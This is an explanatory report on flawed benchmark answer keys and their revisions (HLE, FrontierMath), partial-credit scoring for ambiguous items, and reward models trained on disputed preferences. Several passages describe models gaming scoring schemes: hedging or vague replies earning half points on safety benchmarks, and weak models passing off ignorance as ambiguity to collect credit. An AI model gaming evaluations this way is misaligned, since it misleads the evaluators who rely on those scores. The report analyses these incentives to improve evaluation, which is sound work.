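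| Model | Full set, old | Full set, new | Revised items, old | Revised items, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

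Every model scored higher after the revision, and the ranking on the full set stayed the same except that one tie was broken. But the gaps narrowed, and Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

The scores suggest that the new "full set" used by Zhai and colleagues still contains the uncertain items, though the paper does not say whether it does. Relabeling changes a score by ρ(r − g), the share of revised items times the gain on them. Gemini gained 29.9 points on the revised items and 7.8 overall, so the revised items make up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for GPT-5.2, Grok and both Claude models, 29% for DeepSeek and 24% for Qwen. The gains in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table, and using the text's figure for Qwen also gives 26%. If the researchers had removed the uncertain items, each model's total would also have changed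 by an amount that depended on how well it had done on them, and five models would probably not have agreed so closely.

A score of 48.2% on the new full set probably still includes a good deal of noise. The uncertain items make up 28% of HLE. To get a score on certified questions alone, an evaluator would have to calculate it from the 1,811 items in the other two groups.

The same arithmetic gives each model's accuracy on the unchanged items. For Gemini it is about 48%, almost the same as its score on the revised items. But GPT-5.2 gets about 40% of the unchanged items right and 52.5% of the revised ones, and Grok gets 24% and 43%. All seven models do better on the revised items than on the unchanged ones, and their scores on the revised items are closer together.

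The original filter could explain this. Some fairly easy questions probably entered HLE only because their answer keys were wrong, and once someone fixes the key, most models get them right. The uncertain items may also hold down the scores on the unchanged part. Finally, the models that helped with the repairs may have biased the new keys toward their own answers.

The models also stated how confident they were in each answer. Calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and actual accuracy, with 0 as a perfect match. On the full set, it fell from 56 to 49 for Gemini and from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2. On the revised items, it fell from 74 to 45 for Gemini and from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2. Flawed items had therefore made the models look more overconfident than they were.

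The drop in calibration error on the revised items largely follows from the gain in accuracy. If an overconfident model's accuracy rises by 30 points and its confidence stays the same, its calibration error falls by about 30. For all seven models, the drop in calibration error was within about 3 points of the gain in accuracy. Confidence changed much less. On questions with faulty wording, it rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points after the repair, so low confidence is at most a modest clue that a question is badly worded.

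### FrontierMath and the 42%

Repairs can also show that earlier error estimates were far too low. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark had fatal ambiguities, wrong keys or faulty checking scripts. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, and *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used a rate of 10% to be cautious. A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that a later AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human reviewers would check them. The corrected version came out on June 12, and the final figure was 42%.

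The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the counts. Tiers 1–3 are the main set, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of exceptionally difficult problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI repaired nearly all the flawed problems in Tiers 1–3 but removed 7 of the 19 in Tier 4. Research-level problems may be harder to repair, because a small correction can leave a problem that no one knows how to solve, or one that is too easy.

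The early estimates were so low partly because they were based on errors that someone had noticed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a meaningless formula in the first example problem Epoch AI published. Apparently nobody had reported it before the post's author did, and the problem's writer then confirmed and fixed it. If a mistake could go unreported in a public example, the number of reported errors was a poor guide to how many there were in hundreds of private problems that few people had read.

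The low estimates also affected conclusions about models. In October 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath. Of the remaining 30 points, it attributed 10 to errors in the problems and 20 to problems that were probably too hard for them. With flaws in 42% of the problems, errors alone could have accounted for all 30 points.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that rankings on the new version are similar and that all scores are higher. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 17% in Epoch AI's tests on the original Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 32% on the new one, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. These scores leave out the two public problems, so they correspond to about 8 of 48 problems on the original and 13 of 41 on the new version.

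If Epoch AI had only removed the seven problems, GPT-5.2's score could have risen to 8 of 41, or 19.5%. The other five solved problems must have come from the corrections or from differences between the two runs. Chance matters on a test this small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the original version each solved six problems, but together solved eight different ones.

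### Do models that helped with the repairs gain from them?

Models took part in both revisions, and some object that when a panel of models flags suspicious keys and suggests replacements, the new keys may drift toward the answers such models tend to give. A model with similar training would then gain credit for resembling the panel. The usual reply is that people made the final decisions, but how well this answers the objection depends on the type of flaw.

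The reply is fairly strong when the key is wrong, because an expert can check a proposed answer against something other than a model's opinion. For example, one HLE question was about a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and asked where the damage was. The answer in the old key was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The correct answer is the midbrain, where this nerve originates. A neurologist can confirm that from a textbook, whichever models suggested it.

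Human review gives much less protection when an item is ambiguous, because an expert who checks whether the proposed answer is defensible will correctly find that it is. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have two defensible answers, and the experts accept the panel's preferred answer as the label for all 100. A model that resembles the panel gives that answer on 80 of these items and earns 8 percentage points, while an unrelated model gives it on 40 and earns 4. The first model leads by 4 points even if the two are equally good on everything else, although the experts have approved no false answers.

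Dropping the 100 items or accepting both answers would remove that lead. Rewriting the questions so that only one answer fits should also remove it, as long as both models answer the new versions. The risk is greatest when reviewers change an ambiguous item's answer key but not its wording.

A study of word meanings shows how much such decisions can depend on the reviewers. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) revised a benchmark in which a model reads a word in context and picks its meaning from a list. The lists come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that often divides a word into very similar senses. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, and three professional lexicographers reviewed them independently. The researchers changed a label only if two of the three agreed. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items as unanswerable.

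This procedure is more careful than most, and Philippov and colleagues released each lexicographer's choices and reasons so that others can check them. But the lexicographers often disagreed on the hard items. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.537, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers conclude that some of WordNet's distinctions are too fine even for experts.

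A majority vote on such an item gives a definite label without making the item less ambiguous. Suppose 60% of lexicographers would choose one sense and 40% another. A panel of three would pick the first sense about 65% of the time, and two separate panels would choose the same sense only about 54% of the time. Philippov and colleagues also merged senses that are hard to tell apart, which raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. A top model was significantly less accurate than the experts on the original fine senses, but the difference was no longer detectable under three of the four ways of merging them that were tested.

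Their study includes a check on circularity. Older systems scored several points higher on test sets that the relabeling had not touched after they were retrained on text that newer models had relabeled. That improvement would be hard to explain if the new labels merely reflected the newer models' own tendencies. One of the researchers' systems scored 90.5 on their revised benchmark, but they treated this only as confirmation because a model involved in the relabeling had also supplied the system's training labels.

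*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) similarly used groups of language models to flag labels that were probably wrong and had people correct them. The models' reported scores rose. But an audit that checks only the labels models flag tends to raise scores whether or not they were too low overall, even when people make the corrections.

HLE-Verified allows one more test of the objection. Its researchers work at Alibaba, many of them on the team that develops the Qwen models. If the new answer keys favored Qwen, it should have gained more than its competitors. On the revised items, Qwen gained 34.3 points and the seven models gained 34.4 on average, so there is no sign that the keys favored it. The comparison included no model trained in a very different way, so it doesn't rule out that the keys favor all the leading models over such a model.

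FrontierMath raises the same doubt. Epoch AI now lists the best score on FrontierMath's new Tier 4 as 100%, so one model has matched every answer key in the private set. This could mean that the keys are right, or that the AI-assisted review and the best model make the same mistakes. The first explanation is much more likely in mathematics, where experts can check a solution line by line, but it would be less convincing for ambiguous humanities questions.

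A better test would exclude some model families from the flagging and repair work and compare their gains with those of the families used in it.

### Does a repaired item still test the same thing?

Zhai and colleagues required that repairs keep a question's original purpose, and set aside items that needed substantial changes. The rule worked well for a chemistry question about a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid (fat) molecules. The question gave incorrect masses, so no answer could satisfy its conditions. With the right numbers, the total is 101,553 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and each lipid weighs 1,501, which points to cardiolipin. A chemist still has to do the reasoning the author intended, and it now leads to an answer.

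A computer science question about speculative decoding is less clear. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by letting a second model draft the next words. The main model accepts a drafted word with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities that the main model and the drafting model give to that word. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when, as a sanity check, the same model is used in both roles. The original key was "less than 1", because a graphics chip performs the two calculations in slightly different ways and rounding can make the probabilities differ. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory.

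They classified the old key as incorrect, but an engineer running the check on a real machine could defend it, so the item looks ambiguous between theory and practice. The new version no longer tests knowledge of how hardware behaves. Anyone who knows the formula and sees that a number divided by itself is 1 can answer it. Adding "in exact arithmetic" to the question might have been a better repair, but even that would make it easier by pointing the model to the detail the author wanted it to think of.

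Rewriting an ambiguous question nearly always removes its test of whether a model notices the ambiguity. The AmbigQA version of the *Simpsons* question that specifies a half-hour prime-time show still tests whether a model knows a date, but not whether it notices that "first air" can mean two things. Noticing this may matter more to someone using the model as a research assistant.

An item can also stop testing what its author intended even if its wording stays the same. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. It had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, and the problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. Reviewers who check only that a question is clear and its answer key is correct would not catch this.

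### Why old and new scores don't mix

A revised benchmark usually keeps its name, and people compare old scores with new ones, which can reverse a ranking. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 on both the old and new versions of HLE, but a table that mixed Gemini's old score (40.4%) with GPT-5.2's new score (43.3%) would put GPT-5.2 ahead by 2.9 points.

Gains on the full HLE set ranged from 7.8 points for Gemini to 11.5 for DeepSeek, so adding a fixed number of points to each old score would not correct the scores. The gains differed because the models had matched the flawed answer keys at different rates and did not do equally well after the repairs.

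The difference is larger on FrontierMath. On the original version, Epoch AI reported a record of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. When the new version came out, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's tests with 87% and 88%. The scores alone don't show how much of the increase came from a better model, because 128 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3 were flawed. A perfect model that matched none of the flawed answer keys would have scored only about 57% on those tiers, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% could mean that it solved as many as 87% of the sound problems. It probably solved fewer, because models do match some flawed keys, such as when a correction to the wording leaves the answer the same.

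The surest solution is to run the older models again on the new version. That can be expensive, and developers sometimes withdraw old models. If the evaluator kept each item's results, a cheaper option is to compare models only on the unchanged items, which would be 203 of the original 350 FrontierMath problems. This comparison is fair in that every model answered the same questions and was graded against the same keys, but it covers only part of the benchmark. On HLE, the unchanged items would still include the uncertain ones unless the evaluator removed them.

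## What happens when ambiguous answers earn partial credit?

Partial credit for ambiguous answers comes in four main forms:

- With a fixed half point, any response that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad earns 0.5.
- With several accepted answers, a response earns full credit if it matches any one of them.
- When evaluators score against the spread of human labels, the model gives a probability for each answer, and its score depends on how closely these match the shares of people who chose each one.
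- When evaluators give credit for recognizing the ambiguity, the correct response is to point it out instead of choosing an answer.

A model can do well under one of these and badly under another, because they reward different behavior.

### Half a point for an unclear reply

Safety benchmarks often use the fixed half point. A judge, usually another language model, reads the response to a dangerous request and scores it 0 if harmful, 1 if safe and 0.5 if ambiguous or irrelevant. Shaik and colleagues tested 26 models, small by current standards at 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on AIR-Bench, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench, Simple Safety Tests and BBQ. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias scored by accuracy, so it has no half points.

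Partial credit here goes to ambiguous responses rather than ambiguous items, and the criterion for a half point differs by benchmark. On HarmBench, a response earns a half point if it neither complies with the request nor explicitly refuses. On Simple Safety Tests, it earns a half point if it may be unsafe. SALAD-Bench has no middle grade, so the researchers created one from the judge's estimate of how likely a response was to be unsafe. They set the cutoffs separately for each model, so the same estimate could earn one model a half point and another a full point.

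They then recalculated the rankings with ambiguous responses scored as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and again with those responses removed. Two of the models show how much the scoring choice can matter on HarmBench. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, gave 1% harmful, 86% ambiguous and 13% safe responses. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model trained to follow instructions, gave 22% harmful, 30% ambiguous and 48% safe responses.

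| Ambiguous responses | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 | 13% | 48% |
| Worth 0.25 | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Worth 0.5 | 56% | 63% |
| Worth 0.75 | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| Worth 1 | 99% | 78% |
| Removed | 93% | 69% |

GPT-2 Small goes from 35 points behind to 21 points ahead without a word of its output changing.

For 16 of the models, Shaik and colleagues measured the gap between each model's best and worst rank across these treatments. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average gap was 7.44 places on HarmBench and 0.75 on Simple Safety Tests. Most of the difference probably comes from the share of ambiguous responses, which was 55% on HarmBench and 6% on Simple Safety Tests. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the average gap was 4.50 places on HarmBench and 1.19 on Simple Safety Tests.

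Grades can be wrong even when the ranking is stable. On Simple Safety Tests, the two judges gave opposite verdicts, one safe and one harmful, on 11% of responses. On HarmBench they did so on 4%, and most of their disagreements there were over whether a response was ambiguous.

### Why incoherent models look half safe

A model that answered every request with gibberish would score 50% on this scale, and GPT-2 Small scored only slightly higher, at 56%. Danube2-1.8B, a chat model coherent enough to give harmful responses to 51% of the HarmBench prompts, scored 32%.

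The same thing can happen within one family of models. The 135-million and 360-million-parameter versions of SmolLM2 both gave safe responses 14% of the time. But the larger version gave fewer ambiguous responses (55% instead of 74%) and more harmful ones (30% instead of 12%), so it scored 42% instead of 51%. It was probably better at following requests, including harmful ones.

The larger model's lower score is defensible because that model does more harm. But the smaller model's 51% is of little use to an evaluator who wants to know whether it refuses dangerous requests. A garbled reply shows only that the model could not help with that request, and the same model might comply with a simpler one.

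Shaik and colleagues found several signs that ambiguous grades reflect poor writing more than borderline content. Prompts received more ambiguous grades when the replies were less fluent, less coherent and less related to the request, and models trained to follow instructions received fewer. A classifier trained on 20 of the models predicted which HarmBench responses from six others the judge would find ambiguous, with a balanced accuracy of 83% (chance is 50%).

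No person reviewed the responses that GPT-4o labeled ambiguous, so it may have mislabeled some harmful ones. As a rough check, Llama, the second judge, labeled 14% of the ambiguous HarmBench responses harmful, 12% safe and the rest ambiguous. Half a point therefore seems about right on average for the responses that Llama labeled harmful or safe, but that average covers 16 models and may not hold for any one of them.

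The half point can also reward hedging. If a clear reply would be safe with probability p, it earns p on average, while a vague reply earns 0.5. The vague reply therefore scores higher when p is below 0.5. A developer who tuned a model to this score would push it toward vague replies on the requests it handles worst.

### The adjusted score

To keep incoherent models from ranking too high, Shaik and colleagues propose multiplying the raw score by the share of responses that are not ambiguous:

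S_adj = S_raw × (1 − AR)

where AR is the ambiguity rate. GPT-2 Small drops to 0.56 × 0.14, or 0.08, and Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.63 × 0.70, or 0.44. But Danube2-1.8B gets 0.21, so a model that gave harmful responses half the time ranks above one that did so 1% of the time.

The adjusted score is (s + m/2)(1 − m), where s and m are again the shares of safe and ambiguous responses. When harmful responses become ambiguous, m rises, s stays the same, and the score changes at a rate of h − 1/2 with respect to m, where h is the share of harmful responses. So for any model that is harmful less than half the time, turning a harmful response into an ambiguous one, such as gibberish, lowers the adjusted score. A model with 60% safe, 20% ambiguous and 20% harmful responses gets 0.56. If all of its harmful responses became ambiguous, it would get 0.48.

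Shaik and colleagues describe the adjusted score as a diagnostic, not a calibrated measure of safety, and it shouldn't be used for ranking. They also recommend reporting the ambiguity rate. This is better because readers are unlikely to misread a line that lists GPT-2 Small's answers as 1% harmful, 86% ambiguous and 13% safe.

### Accepting several answers

ImageNet is the best-known case of accepting several answers. Each of the 50,000 images in its validation set has one of 1,000 labels, although many photos show several objects. A photo of a desk with a computer, lamp and mouse has the label "monitor". Some classes are near duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

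Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels, using image classifiers to propose candidates. Where all the classifiers agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without review. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged whether each candidate was present. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. They dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no label left. A classifier earned full credit if its top answer was any accepted label. The new labels also corrected mistakes, so the results don't separate the effect of ambiguity from the effect of wrong original labels.

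Every classifier's score rose, but the best ones gained the least. ResNet-50 gained 6.8 points, from 76.1% to 82.9%, while Noisy Student, the top single model, gained 2.2. Noisy Student's lead over the next model, BiT-L, shrank from 0.83 points to 0.01.

Beyer and colleagues trace part of this to guessing. Of the images labeled "desktop computer", 87% also showed a monitor and 78% a keyboard. A classifier that chose at random among the correct labels would have matched the key on 29.9% of these images, but Noisy Student matched it on 71.1%. Its training labels came from the same process as the test labels, so it had learned which correct answer the key tended to contain. Accepting every correct label removes the advantage this gave it.

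A newer revision of ImageNet's labels shows a similar pattern. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that 33.3% of the images need more than one label. With the revised labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points for classifiers trained on labeled images but by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose models that handle both images and text. The general-purpose models probably gained more because they had learned less about how ImageNet was labeled.

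This kind of partial credit can be too generous. One photo in the revision has eight accepted labels, including "computer mouse", "desk", "T-shirt" and "window shade", and any of them earns full marks. A model that can't identify the breed of a dog can name the tennis ball next to it. Volkov and colleagues therefore warn against comparing these scores with the old ones. They also test models on images cropped to contain one labeled object, which effectively rewrites the question so that it has a single correct answer again.

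Deciding how many answers to accept requires judgment. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the list depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they settled on labeling only the objects that stand out at first glance.

### Scoring against the spread of human labels

When evaluators score against a list of accepted answers, a reading that half of people share counts the same as one that only a few would defend. Evaluators can keep track of how common each reading is by asking many people and comparing the model's output with the distribution of their answers.

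Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced a dataset called ChaosNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. In natural language inference, a reader sees a short context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The older datasets SNLI and MNLI used the majority label of five annotators. ChaosNLI has 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from those datasets on which only three of the five had agreed, and for each of 1,532 items from a related task about explaining events in a story.

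With 100 labels per item, it is much easier to tell an ambiguous item from one with a wrong key. One item describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called the statement definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither", so the old key was wrong. Another item describes someone gliding under a huge parachute, with the statement that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50–50 between "definitely correct" and "neither", so the item is ambiguous.

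To compare the human shares p with a model's probabilities q, Nie and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JSD = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where m = (p + q)/2

KL(p‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p_i log(p_i/m_i) over the possible answers and measures how far p is from m. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The distance penalizes a model for being certain where people are divided. On the parachute item, it is 0 for a model that gives each of the two readings 50%, about 0.17 for one that gives them 70% and 30%, and 0.56 for one that is certain of either reading.

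When a second group of 100 people labeled a sample of the items, their distance from the first group was 0.04 to 0.07. The best models of the time were 0.21 to 0.31 away, depending on the dataset. Their accuracy against the majority label also fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Nie and colleagues question whether progress on the divided items means much, since the majority label on a 51–49 item is close to random. The models were BERT and others of its generation, so their results are out of date.

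Scoring a model against the spread of human answers removes the incentive to guess, because the model does best by reporting how it expects people to answer. But if the test contains only disputed items, this scoring can reward hedging on every item. On the MNLI items, giving each of the three answers a probability of one third produced a distance of 0.302, lower (better) than any of the nine models achieved. Including clear items would fix this, since an even three-way split has a distance of 0.68 from a unanimous answer.

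The method also rewards a model for predicting annotators' opinions, even when they are wrong. That suits questions about how people understand a sentence, but on a factual question where most annotators share a misconception, the model would score highest by predicting it.

### Forced choices and sets of acceptable ratings

Nie and colleagues told annotators to choose the best category even when they felt uncertain. An even split among 100 annotators could therefore come from two groups of 50, each sure of a different answer, or from 100 people who found both answers reasonable and had to pick one.

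How evaluators collect human ratings matters when they check whether an AI judge agrees with people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, in which raters select a single rating for each item, with response sets, in which they select every rating they consider reasonable.

Suppose that 60 of 100 items have one reasonable rating and that either rating is reasonable on the other 40.

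| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear items | 58 | 48 |
| Same choice as the raters on the other 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Agreement under forced choice | 68% | 78% |
| Agreement with response sets | 98% | 88% |

Forced choice favors Judge B, which makes six times as many real mistakes but happens to break ties the way people do. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by forced choice in the worst case performed 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Response sets depend on careful raters, because a rater who accepts every rating makes every judge look perfect.

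### Safe under one policy, unsafe under another

A safety case can be ambiguous because the policy doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. ASSEBench, a collection of recorded actions by AI agents, has two human labels for each safety case, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) treated a case as ambiguous if its two labels differed, and sampled 150 ambiguous and 150 clear cases to test AI judges.

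When a lenient policy replaced a strict one, four small judges reversed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, reversed 59%. Half a point would be a poor description of a case whose verdict reversed, because the case is unsafe under one policy and safe under the other. Rewriting each item to state the policy's threshold would give it a definite answer.

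Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators confirmed that each new version was equivalent. The small judges reversed 1.1% to 7.6% more verdicts after these rewordings than when given the identical prompt again, depending on the judge. Of all their reversals in the rewording tests, 18% to 43% were on clear cases after an equivalent rewording. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict no more often after a rewording than on a plain rerun, but 31% of its reversals in the rewording tests were still of this kind.

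Changing the threshold reversed several times as many verdicts as rewording did, so the paper's numbers don't support its conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". They do show that an unstable verdict is poor evidence of an ambiguous case. An evaluator who gave half a point whenever a judge's verdict changed would also give it to many clear cases. The problem would probably be worse in ordinary use, because only about 10% of ASSEBench cases are ambiguous, compared with half of those in the sample.

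### Credit for noticing the ambiguity

Under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, a model that admits it cannot tell earns 0, while a guess might earn 1. This is a bad incentive if the user could act on the guess. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) gives the example of a photo of unlabeled capsules that might be vitamins or illicit drugs. If the user asks how to store them, a confident answer could be dangerous.

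HumblePRM is a reward model that grades a response in steps. It gives one grade for describing the image accurately and another for judging whether the image shows enough to support a conclusion. A model that describes the capsules correctly but then declares them safe loses credit on the second step. Reddy and colleagues compared HumblePRM with an otherwise identical reward model that graded only the final outcome.

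The trained models were tested on 931 image-question pairs that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had all classified as ambiguous. A response counted as correct only if it declined to answer because of the ambiguity, so confident refusals were marked wrong along with confident answers.

| Model and training | Ambiguous images | Clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, before training | 48.7% | 47.4% |
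| Qwen 3.5 2B, outcome reward | 48.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, HumblePRM | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, before training | 59.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, outcome reward | 55.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, HumblePRM | 63.6% | 63.2% |

Rewarding only the outcome improved results on clear images but not on ambiguous ones, while HumblePRM improved results on both. A model could raise its score on ambiguous images by declining everything, so Reddy and colleagues checked how often the models wrongly declined on clear, safe images. Qwen's rate rose from 0.3% to 4.8% with HumblePRM and to 11.7% with the outcome reward.

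The size of the improvement is uncertain, partly because it depends on the grading rubric. In the main test, Qwen recognized the ambiguity in ambiguous images 48.7% of the time before training and 61.6% after training with HumblePRM. Under the rubric used to check whether the model wrongly declined to answer, those figures were 21.8% and 91.1%. GPT-5.4 helped choose the test items and graded the responses, and no human checked either step.

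Giving credit for recognizing ambiguity can also encourage a weak model to pass off ignorance as ambiguity. Suppose a model thinks that an item is ambiguous with probability q, and that it would answer a clear version correctly with probability a. If only an admission earns credit on ambiguous items and only a correct answer earns credit on clear ones, calling the item ambiguous earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)a. Calling it ambiguous pays when

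q > a / (1 + a)

A strong model with a = 0.9 gains from calling an item ambiguous when q is above 47%, and a weak one with a = 0.3 gains when q is above 23%. Taking away a point for each clear item that a model calls ambiguous would raise these thresholds to 66% and 57%, so the weak model would gain much less from calling items ambiguous. Evaluators can also require the model to name what is missing, such as a label on the capsules, which is harder to fake than a general statement of doubt.

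## What does a reward model learn from comparisons on which people disagree?

When people disagree on a preference pair, developers usually record only the majority's choice. This affects the size of the rewards the reward model learns, and later training can magnify the effect.

### From votes to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into scores. If r_A and r_B are the rewards for two responses, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

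P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r_A − r_B

The predicted probability depends only on d, the gap between the two responses' scores. If the gap is 0, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. If it is 3, the higher-scoring response has a 95% chance. The loss for each judgment is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose, and training minimizes the average loss.

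Suppose 60% of people prefer A. If the developer trains on every vote, the average loss is

−0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

The slope of this loss with respect to d is P − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when P is 0.6 and d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer trains only on the majority label, the loss is −ln P and its slope is P − 1, which is always negative, so a wider gap always lowers the loss.

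| Reward gap | Predicted share preferring A | Loss, every vote | Loss, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.01 | 0.01 |

In practice the gap stays finite, because developers stop training and because the model has to score many similar pairs at once. Suppose it is trained on many pairs that split people 60/40 in the same way, each labeled by the majority vote of five annotators. The more popular kind of response wins about 68% of these majority votes, which gives a gap of 0.77. With 101 annotators per pair it would win about 98%, for a gap of nearly 4. Using more annotators per pair therefore makes majority labels a worse guide to how divided people are.

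### How a small gap grows

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyze the best solution to this problem. The trained chatbot gives each response y with a probability proportional to

π_start(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π_start(y) is the starting model's probability of giving that response and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model finds A and B equally likely and β is 0.1, the reward gap of 0.41 is in effect multiplied by ten. The odds in favor of A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the 60/40 split turns into 98/2. Even a 51/49 split becomes 60/40. With β = 1 the chatbot would match the original split, and with no penalty at all it would always give the response that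 51% prefer.

The starting model's probabilities can also outweigh the votes. If it favored B by 99 to 1, the trained chatbot would give A only 37% of the time at β = 0.1, although most people prefer A. Xiao and colleagues found similarly lopsided probabilities in many pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, an older open model, possibly because longer responses are less probable. They call the extreme case, in which a minority view almost disappears, "preference collapse". This can happen even if the reward model is perfect, so training on every vote does not by itself preserve a divided opinion. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, under which the best solution matches the reward model's preference shares. In experiments, this penalty reduced the mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and by 41% on the smaller OPT-1.3B.

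Matching the shares isn't obviously better for users, though. A chatbot that always gives A pleases 60% of people, while one that gives A 60% of the time and B otherwise pleases 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²). The case against always giving A is stronger when the same people are in the minority on many prompts, or when a third response, such as a clarifying question, would suit both groups.

### What people disagree about

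To study real disagreement, Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators for each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators for each. The HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, so the difference between an annotator's two scores shows which response they preferred and how strongly. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

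The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
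| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these pairs are ambiguous because both responses are defensible. For example, one prompt asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and there is no fact about which nonsense poem is better. But if an annotator overlooked a false statement, one response may be better, in which case the vote against it is a mistake.

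Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste causes most disagreement. Their evidence is good but not decisive. Their list of causes has no category for inattention, and two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement can usually find one. Three of the researchers independently labeled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate, with Cohen's kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

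### Agreed and divided pairs get similar gaps

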